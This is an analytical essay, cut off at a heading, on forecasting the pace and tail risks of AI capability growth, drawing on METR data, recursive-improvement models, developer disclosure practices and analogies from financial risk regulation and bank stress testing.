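If every driver of progress eventually runs out, progress should follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts as "technically true" the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but we can't use the slogan to predict when the curve will flatten.

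Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models and estimated that the inflection, the point of fastest growth, fell on 6 June 2025. They called this a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a firm forecast. A later conference version, *Position*, also puts the inflection in the past.

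A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve therefore implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. (This is a rough inference from the position of the inflection.)

Later models exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data used for the fit, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, though its wide interval included the ceiling. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling, as was METR's longest estimate in November. METR's old seven-month trend also did badly, though its error was much smaller than the sigmoid's. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model in the data, the trend implies only about 9.5 hours by November.

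Ge and colleagues got this result partly because they minimised squared errors in minutes rather than in the logarithm of minutes. A 10 per cent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes then counts ten times as much as a 100 per cent error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, so a few recent models, whose horizons were also very uncertain, largely determined the curve. The sigmoid had a much lower squared error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms.

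They also proposed a model of two drivers:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each driver follows its own sigmoid, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. This version stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. Actual horizons had risen well above that trend by November and were still doubling quickly, so this forecast has also failed so far.

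The underlying idea can still hold despite these failures, because new drivers can replace old ones. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of a single sigmoid only slows down, and so does the growth of the product of a fixed set of sigmoids. Progress can speed up only if a new driver arrives, as reasoning did. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this by leaving open whether another breakthrough will come. The forecast then depends on the number and timing of future breakthroughs, which is what the forecaster was trying to predict.

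### Advances that cause further advances

AI research by AI could be a driver that renews itself. A simple way to model this is a Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who described it in 1971. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and financial analysts use it for bursts of trading. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

μ is the background rate, t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past events, and φ is the extra rate that each event causes, which fades with time. The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that one event causes directly.

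For AI, the background events could be advances by human researchers. Each advance leads to better models, which help to find n more advances, and each of those leads to another n. If n is below 1, one outside advance yields a total of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

The expected total is 2 when n is 0.5 and 10 when n is 0.9. It has no limit when n is 1 or more. The table assumes, only for illustration, that each round takes three months.

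| Branching ratio | Total after one year | Total after three years | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 24.5 | No limit |

A process dies out at 0.9 and explodes at 1.1, but the totals after a year are only 4.1 and 6.1, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's November assessment that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This would correspond to a branching ratio of about 0.41 if the cascade had already finished, but the ratio is higher if later rounds are still to come.

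The analogy with earthquakes may be wrong in several ways. An aftershock's influence fades, but an improved research model stays useful until a better one replaces it. If every advance permanently raised the research rate by the same amount, progress would grow exponentially, however small that amount was. A Hawkes process in which each event's influence fades is a reasonable model only if advances also make later ones harder to find.

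The branching ratio may also change as models improve. It could rise because better models do more of the research, or fall because the easy discoveries have already been made. In a standard Hawkes process, each event triggers others independently, but research projects compete for the same chips. If a company can test only one of two new ideas, the two may not lead to twice as many further ideas as one would.

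Estimating the ratio is difficult even with plenty of data. In 2013 Stephen Hardiman and colleagues found ratios close to 1 for trading in American share-index futures. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette objected that a changing background rate can make the ratio look much higher than it is. In AI, spending and computing power have grown throughout the period on record, so a forecaster could easily mistake their effects for feedback.

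### Research feedback against diminishing returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought considers a world in which AI can do all AI research but the supply of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

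In a simple model, whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. After one doubling of efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next two take 4.2 and 3.0 months. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months.

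Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. It uses a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency, a compromise between estimates of about eight months for training language models and four for running them. The eight-month estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort had doubled every 12 months, that interval would put r between 0.86 and 2.4, which is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion.

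Past researchers also had more computing power every year, which may have produced some of the gains that the calculation attributes to their effort. Forethought recognises that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments and that training runs take months, but argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten both experiments and training runs.

The November evidence from Anthropic bears on this. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: capability to research labour, labour to total research effort (which also needs computing power), and effort back to capability. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than expected. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But the doubling doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, and Davidson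 thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

Small uncertainties multiply in a loop like this. Suppose a 1 per cent gain going into each of the three links produces a gain of 0.8 to 1.1 per cent coming out. The strength of the whole loop then ranges from 0.51 to 1.33. If that strength acted like a branching ratio, the total effect of an outside advance would be about twice its direct effect at the bottom of the range and unlimited at the top.

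### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines most of these drivers. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that horizons become easier to extend as they grow. It then models "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can replace the best human researchers. After that, progress depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

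The group runs the model many times with different parameter values. It says that only some of these values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". Its forecasts have changed a lot in a short time.

| Update | Main reason | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model of how AI speeds up research | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Faster horizon trend and a lower required horizon | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
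| August 2026 | New ways to set the target, from coding speed-ups and revenue | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | AI that can replace the best researchers is likely in 2027 |

The April revision shows how much the parameters matter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80 per cent horizon required for full automation of coding from three years of work to one. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles steadily, and a working year has 2,000 hours, the old values give a wait of 69 months and the new ones 44. New data justified some of the change in doubling time, but the required horizon was largely a matter of judgement.

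By August the group itself saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon is needed to fully automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Less than three months before November, even the most aggressive version of the model gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that AI would produce a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month. The November result surprised others too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

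An event that a model gave a 4 per cent chance is far less surprising than a 25-standard-deviation loss, and such events will sometimes happen even if the model is good. It should still reduce confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster gave the model an 80 per cent chance of being right and a looser alternative 20 per cent. If the alternative had put the chance of such a speed-up at 20 per cent, it would now have a 56 per cent chance of being right, making it slightly more likely than the original. The size of the surprise is also uncertain, because METR gives a wide range for the total speed-up.

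The group kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. The remaining runs give a median date of February 2027 for AI that can replace the best human researchers. The date is later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The group also published simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering makes the model match the latest observation but cannot add a mechanism the model lacks. If something outside the model caused the speed-up, the surviving runs reproduce it for the wrong reason, and their later forecasts may be badly off. The group examined possible causes of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

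### Whether modelling the drivers solves the problem

Modelling the drivers of AI progress mostly moves the uncertainty into the model's parameters. Instead of guessing whether a trend will last, the forecaster has to guess the returns to research, the limits set by computing power and how skilled AI must be to replace researchers. There is little data on any of these, and they may change as AI improves.

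Moving to a driver model is still worthwhile because it can include events that have never happened, such as the full automation of research, and some of its assumptions can be checked early. For example, the AI Futures Project's filtered runs typically imply that by September 2026 AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. Staff at an AI company could test that directly. Outsiders would find it harder, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

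The parameters matter more the further ahead the forecast looks. With three-month rounds, branching ratios of 0.4 and 0.9 give totals of 1.6 and 2.7 after six months, but 1.7 and 7.5 after three years. A safety team planning for its next round of tests can therefore start from the recent trend and widen the margin for a possible change of pace. For a forecast several years ahead, it should calculate the 5 per cent threshold for several plausible values of each uncertain parameter, because a single threshold would hide most of the risk.

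## Developers who respond to measurement and forecasts

The models in the last section treat research, chips and feedback almost as natural processes. In practice, developers and governments read forecasts and act on them, and developers decide which results forecasters get to see. Strategic behavior does not by itself distinguish AI from finance, because traders also react to each other and to risk models, and some of the worst losses in finance have come from those reactions.

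### When risk models cause losses

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the term for risk that traders create and amplify by reacting to one another. They compare it to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do, unlike roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel. Banks' use of VaR can create endogenous risk. A bank whose VaR gets too high sells some of its assets. If many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they all sell at once, prices fall further, and VaR rises again.

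The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998, bought bonds that were hard to sell and bet against similar bonds that were easier to sell, expecting their prices to converge. Its success attracted imitators, including the trading desks of large investment banks. According to Danielsson and Shin, this competition narrowed the price gaps, and calm markets encouraged everyone to borrow more. When some traders began to close their positions in the summer of 1998, prices moved against the rest, who then had to sell to meet their lenders' demands. Danielsson and Shin argue that so much borrowing and imitation was bound to cause a collapse eventually.

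The losses of August 2007 followed a similar pattern. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's worst-performing shares and betting against the best. They inferred from the results that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio quickly on 7 and 8 August, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The sale hurt funds whose models had chosen the same shares. Many of them cut their positions, which added to the losses and made them miss part of the rebound on 10 August.

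Khandani and Lo call this account tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they later used transaction data to trace the selling back to July. They added that traders who normally buy when others are selling withdrew temporarily, starting on 8 August.

Economists described the general problem in the 1970s. The Lucas critique is that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Danielsson (2024), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people's reactions stay hidden until a crisis, so data from ordinary times contain little information about them.

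### A few developers instead of many traders

AI differs from markets mainly in how private information becomes public. Danielsson (2025) points out in *Financial Risk Forecasting* that prices both reflect the underlying assets and prompt traders to act. A trader who learns something important usually has to buy or sell to profit from it, and the trade moves a price that everyone can see. A developer that makes a breakthrough can profit by using the new model in its own research, without changing any public number.

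The number of participants also matters. Danielsson and Shin accept that an analyst can treat risk like roulette when traders hold varied opinions and positions. If 10,000 traders make independent errors, the error in their average is about 1 per cent of a typical trader's error. With five developers, the error is about 45 per cent. A single company's decision to delay a model can also hold back the whole public frontier.

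### Smoothed returns

Finance has a model for values that people report late. Some hedge funds hold assets that rarely trade, so they have to estimate what the assets are worth, and their estimates tend to lag behind the true values. In 2004, Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov modelled a fund's reported return as a weighted average of its recent true returns. With three periods, the formula is

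reported return = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + θ₂Rₜ₋₂

Rₜ is the true return in period t. The weights θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ add up to 1, so every true gain or loss eventually appears in full. If true returns are independent and equally volatile, the reported volatility is the true volatility multiplied by

√(θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂²)

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio of reported to true volatility is √0.38, or about 0.62. A fund with a true volatility of 5 per cent a month would report about 3.1 per cent, and a VaR calculated from the reported figure would be far too low.

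Smoothing makes neighbouring returns correlated, because each reported return partly repeats the one before. With these weights the correlation is 0.55, which an analyst could easily detect in ten years of monthly data. For the six half-yearly gains in the ECI frontier, the correlation between neighbouring gains is about −0.1, with a standard error of roughly 0.4, so six gains are too few to show whether developers have been smoothing.

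### Staggered releases and withheld models

The smoothing model fits a developer that makes a sudden advance and releases it in stages, perhaps starting with a small model that is cheaper to run. A developer that withholds steady progress and then releases it all at once has the opposite effect. In the table below, two imaginary companies each gain 10 index points in a year.

| Index points gained | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
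|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, true gain | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company A, public gain | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Company B, true gain | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Company B, public gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Outsiders would see a jump at company B, which progressed steadily, and more gradual progress at company A, which had the breakthrough, so a jump model fitted to the public gains would misjudge both companies.

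Competition limits how much one company can distort the frontier. If a rival is three months behind and publishes promptly, the leader can hold the public frontier back by only three months. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, releasing the withheld model would produce a step of 3.5 points.

Claude Mythos Preview shows why the size of the lead matters. Anthropic says its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its partners got access. Restricting the model probably made little difference to the general frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about the same as outside estimates for Mythos Preview. But in hacking, Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of trend than GPT-5.5, so anyone judging by the best publicly available model would have underestimated what AI could do.

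OpenAI has also published results from models before releasing them. It announced o3's benchmark scores in December 2024 but did not release the model until April 2025. o3 was the first record to suggest a faster trend instead of two jumps, so a forecaster who counted the announcement could have had that warning about four months earlier. However, the released version was not identical to the one OpenAI tested.

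In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (October 2026). The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Without that total, outsiders could not tell a very capable model from a weaker one that had tried many more problems. Even with the total, they cannot convert the result into an index score, because they cannot run the model on the benchmarks used for other models.

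### How delays change the measured rate of progress

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not affect the measured rate of progress, because it shifts every date by the same amount. A changing delay does. If true capability rises at a steady rate g and the delay is d years, then

measured rate = g × (1 − change in d per year)

If a developer cuts its delay from six months to two over the course of a year, the change in d is −1/3, and progress appears 1.33 times as fast as it is. A shrinking delay could account for all of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled only if the delay fell by about 11 months in a year. That is implausible, since Anthropic would have had to start out withholding its models for at least that long.

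Mixing released and unreleased models in one data series may cause a smaller distortion. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. If analysts date old models by release and new ones by completion, a typical six-week delay between the two could alone raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 over a year. This is a rough illustration, and METR's chart may not date models this way. A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping two series, one dated by public release and the other by earliest known use.

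### Training towards the benchmark

Goodhart's law applies to AI when developers use benchmark scores as targets. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only because of independent measurement error, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A company that publishes only that score can therefore appear to have made a leap without improving its models.

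Developers can also distort scores unintentionally. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems during training (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

Targeting creates a false jump only when its effect on scores changes. If training for the tests adds 3 points to every model's score, the gains between models are still correct. If a developer starts doing it with one model, that model appears to jump by an extra 3 points, and later gains look normal. Doing a little more of it with every release can also look like a trend break.

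Differences between companies make acceleration harder to measure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimated speed-up is smaller when it includes all developers, and gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The public scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

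Benchmark designers react to developers too. When models approach the maximum score on a test, researchers write a harder one, and companies then train for the skills it measures. dprkay suggests that this feedback might bias capability indices towards straight lines. If so, a steady trend is weaker evidence of steady progress than it seems. Private tests written after a model's training has ended are better for checking whether a gain is general.

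Developers can have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score may oblige them to add costly safeguards. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

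This does not prove that Anthropic adjusted its estimate to stay below the threshold. But a difference in judgement well within the margin of error can move an estimate across a threshold. Publishing the full range of estimates and the probability of having crossed the threshold would make such judgements easier to check.

### Redacted evidence

METR's November assessment is the most detailed outside study so far of progress inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny, it drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data about benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The stated aim was to remove what the company, as quoted by METR, called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

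The evidence left after redaction is not a random sample. A new training method that could cause a jump would also help a rival, so Anthropic has a reason to redact it. A forecaster who relies only on the published evidence could miss the main cause of the next jump, which is another form of the peso problem.

dprkay points out that METR's report quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favoured interpretation appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Because of the redaction, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's progress reflects a jump or a faster trend. Progress might slow once the effect of a one-off improvement has passed, but the faster pace could last if the company can keep extending the factor.

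METR's conclusions about risk are still useful, because it was free to publish the main ones and to say whether its findings depended on redacted information. A forecaster can treat these conclusions as the judgement of well-informed experts, allowing for some error, but cannot recalculate them or test how much they depend on a particular assumption.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for much of their evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported that judgment.

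Publication adds another delay. METR (2026) dates its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, but they appeared on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. By then METR had published its longer assessment, which was based on much more internal information.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the process it describes. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe risk in equilibrium as a fixed point, in which the risk people perceive leads them to act in ways that produce that same level of risk. The idea applies to public forecasts of AI.

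Suppose a dangerous jump has a 20 per cent chance of happening next year if developers don't react to the forecast. Suppose also that each percentage point in the published forecast makes them cautious enough to lower that chance by half a point. A forecast of 20 per cent would then cut the chance to 10 per cent, making the forecast too high. The only accurate forecast is about 13.3 per cent, because 20 − 0.5 × 13.3 ≈ 13.3.

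A warning could also start a race among companies to reach the breakthrough first. If each percentage point in the forecast instead raises the true chance by half a point, the accurate forecast is 40 per cent. Anthropic made its redactions out of concern about this kind of reaction, since it expects rivals to use information about its progress to speed up their own.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate public forecast is possible if people's response changes continuously with the forecast. A policy with a threshold can break this condition. Suppose a government pauses AI development whenever the published chance of a dangerous jump is 15 per cent or more, and a pause reduces the true chance from 20 to 5 per cent. Any forecast of at least 15 per cent triggers a pause and makes the true chance 5 per cent, while any lower forecast leaves it at 20, so no published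 forecast can be accurate, although the policy may work well.

Backtesting penalises warnings that people heed. Danielsson notes that we don't know about financial crises that someone prevented, and the same problem would arise with AI. Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. If developers did slow down, forecasts of very fast progress in 2027 would look badly wrong, even if they would have been accurate without the slowdown.

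Responses that only restrict access are easier for forecasters to handle. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, it may have prevented attacks, but it did not undo the gain in capability. Forecasts of the model's capabilities could therefore still be tested, but judging a forecast of the harm it would cause would require estimating what would have happened after a general release.

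A partial remedy is to publish conditional forecasts. A forecaster could give one probability of a jump if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, and another if a pause holds it constant. After a pause, only the second forecast would count in the backtest. This makes scoring fairer, but it divides an already small number of half-year windows between conditions. The forecaster must also define the conditions in advance, or they could excuse any failed forecast by pointing to a change in policy.

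### What disclosure rules could repair

Company accounts offer a useful comparison. Listed companies must publish results at regular intervals, which prevents them from publishing only after a success. They must also follow common accounting standards, which make one year's figures comparable with the next. An independent auditor can examine the underlying records and must say if the evidence is inadequate.

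Most of the AI rules of 2026 address risk management and incident reporting rather than capability forecasting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, so neither gives forecasters a regular series of capability scores.

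California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, but the public does not see these summaries. Companies may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. Those records could help a later investigation, but they would not help someone forecast next year's frontier models.

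Illinois's approach is closer to financial auditing. Its law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits will be more useful for forecasting if auditors check capability measurements and publish their results than if they only check that a company has followed its own framework.

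In an independent review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the published evidence inadequate. METR discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, an error that readers of the report could not have found from the summary alone. It also criticised the survey's small sample and framing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

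The most useful disclosure for tail forecasts would be for each large developer to report the score of its best model, released or not, on the same two dates every year. An auditor could confirm that the developer had included its best model, used the agreed test conditions and reported any training aimed at the benchmarks. This would largely remove the distortions from staggered releases and withheld models without revealing how the developer had achieved its score.

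Developers might still object that a high score alone could provoke a race. Delaying publication by three months would reduce that risk without changing the dates attached to the scores. Regulators could receive the scores immediately, since they may need to act before publication.

Audited scores would still be imperfect. Auditors cannot create a market price for an asset that rarely trades, and they cannot accurately measure a model that already solves the hardest available tests. An official index would also become an obvious target for developers, so its administrators would need to keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and show that changes in the index came from better models rather than easier questions.

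## Stress tests, expert judgement and market prices where data run out

Even complete disclosure would give forecasters only two new scores a year from each developer. Banks have a similar shortage of data on operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures. For years, regulators let large banks estimate the most extreme of these losses with their own statistical models. Regulators found the results so hard to trust that they decided to replace the models with a formula.

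### A one-in-1,000-year loss from ten years of data

Under the advanced measurement approach in the international Basel II rules, a bank had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in all but one year in 1,000. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) reports that many banks had only 10 or 15 years of data. The rules required each bank to use its own loss data, other firms' loss data, scenarios written by experts, and measures of how good its controls were.

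Most banks used the loss distribution approach, in which an analyst estimates how many losses occur in a typical year and fits a fat-tailed curve to their sizes. A computer then simulates many thousands of years by drawing a number of losses and a size for each. The capital requirement is the total yearly loss that only 0.1 per cent of the simulated years exceed.

In such extreme years, a single huge loss usually makes up most of the total. If a bank has ten sizeable losses a year, its one-in-1,000-year total is therefore close to the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. Ten years of data contain about 100 losses, so the analyst has to extrapolate far beyond the largest. As an illustration, suppose the logarithms of the losses are normally distributed, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.5. With 100 losses, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.15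 to 2.85. Even if the analyst knows the median loss exactly, the capital estimate at the top of the interval is 13 times the estimate at the bottom. Ames and colleagues describe a real bank whose data were about equally consistent with capital requirements of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion.

The largest industry database held some 350,000 losses from 65 firms, but it was anonymous, so a bank often could not tell whether a loss was relevant to its own business. Banks that had no part in setting LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could see their capital requirements rise because other banks had paid fines for rigging it. American regulators worried that banks would write mild scenarios to hold less capital. Bankers widely believed that the regulators would let scenarios raise a requirement but never lower it.

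### The formula that replaced the models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the models because they were complex and because banks' methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results. In the final version, which the Committee agreed in 2017,

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

B depends on the size of the bank's business, and L is 15 times its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. If L equals B, the requirement is B. If the bank's losses double, the requirement rises by only 24 per cent. Supervisors can ignore past losses and use B alone, as the European Union does. US regulators proposed this year to eliminate the advanced approaches and standardise operational risk, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge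 Framework* reports that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its new capital rules at the start of December.

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, tested the 2016 draft of the formula, which gave extra weight to very large losses. They simulated banks whose true risk never changed and found that the capital requirement could still more than double from one year to the next. Risk staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse objected in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the formula does not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk, and that a bank therefore gains little by improving its controls.

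Ames and colleagues suggest a compromise that could also suit AI. A bank would estimate a less extreme threshold, such as the 95 per cent level, and the regulator would multiply it by a fixed factor. An AI developer could estimate the half-yearly gain that it has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding, and set its safety margin at an agreed multiple of that gain. A few years of data can check such an estimate at least roughly. The multiple would be a policy choice rather than a measurement, but people could see and debate it, whereas a model with a fitted tail hides the same judgement in the choice of curve.

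### Stress tests

A regulator can stress-test banks without estimating the probability of a crisis. It specifies a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and each bank calculates whether it would have enough capital left.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares finance with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarine operations. All five fields combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

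Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI. Developers would model how a dangerous capability could lead to actual harm, independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The proposal draws on practice in other industries, but nobody has yet tried all of it on AI. The review acknowledges that a fixed requirement offers much weaker guarantees for AI than for engineered structures. Engineers can calculate from physics whether a hull will withstand a given pressure, but no comparable theory predicts what a large AI model will do.

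The usefulness of a stress test depends on its scenario. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's stress tests until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later blamed the tests' failure on a house-price scenario that was too mild and a model the regulator had not kept up to date.

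Openness might help to catch such errors. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). But a bank that knows the scenario can arrange its business to survive that scenario and little else, much as AI developers can train towards a published benchmark.

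### A reverse stress test for AI

In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from a failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. British regulators began requiring banks to run these tests after the financial crisis. The method suits AI because the analyst can describe a failure precisely without knowing how likely it is.

Suppose a developer fails if its models reach a dangerous level before its safeguards are ready. It starts work on the safeguards when a test shows that its models have passed a warning level, M points below the dangerous one. It tests every T months, and the safeguards take R months to build. In the worst case, the models pass the warning level just after a test, so the developer loses T months before it notices. If capability grows by g points a month and there is also a jump of J points, the developer is too late when

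J + g × (T + R) > M

Take a warning level 14 ECI points below the dangerous one, which is a year of progress at the recent rate, and safeguards that take four months. The table gives the limits in the worst case. (The figures for M and R are assumptions, and the rest is arithmetic.)

| Time between tests | Longest reaction time | Fastest safe rate with no jump | Largest safe jump at the recent rate |
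|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 17 points a year | 2.3 points |
| 3 months | 7 months | 24 points a year | 5.8 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 28 points a year | 7.0 points |
| 1 month | 5 months | 34 points a year | 8.2 points |

With six months between tests, a trend 20 per cent faster than expected would use up what looked like a full year's margin. A jump half the size of the one that may have accompanied the first reasoning models (about 4.7 points) would do the same. Testing every two months would leave enough time for a jump of that size or a doubling of the rate, but not both. Testing even more often helps less and less, because the four months needed to build the safeguards make up most of the delay.

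No testing schedule is adequate for a jump larger than the whole margin, because a single new model would go from below the warning level to above the dangerous one. A developer could guard against this only by having safeguards ready before training the model, or by testing the model during training and before its staff start to use it.

The same method works for a regulator's deadlines. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical incident. In that time the frontier gains about 0.6 points at the recent rate, and it would gain less than 6 even at ten times that rate. But a jump in capability is not a critical incident, so it would not trigger this deadline. The confidential summaries the state receives about risks from internal models are more relevant. They are due every three months by default, so the state might not learn of a jump for that long.

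This schedule could also be too slow if growth speeds up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a notice about a pilot study, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If two years of progress at the recent rate took three months, a 14-point margin would last about six weeks, half the interval between summaries.

### Scenarios with prices attached

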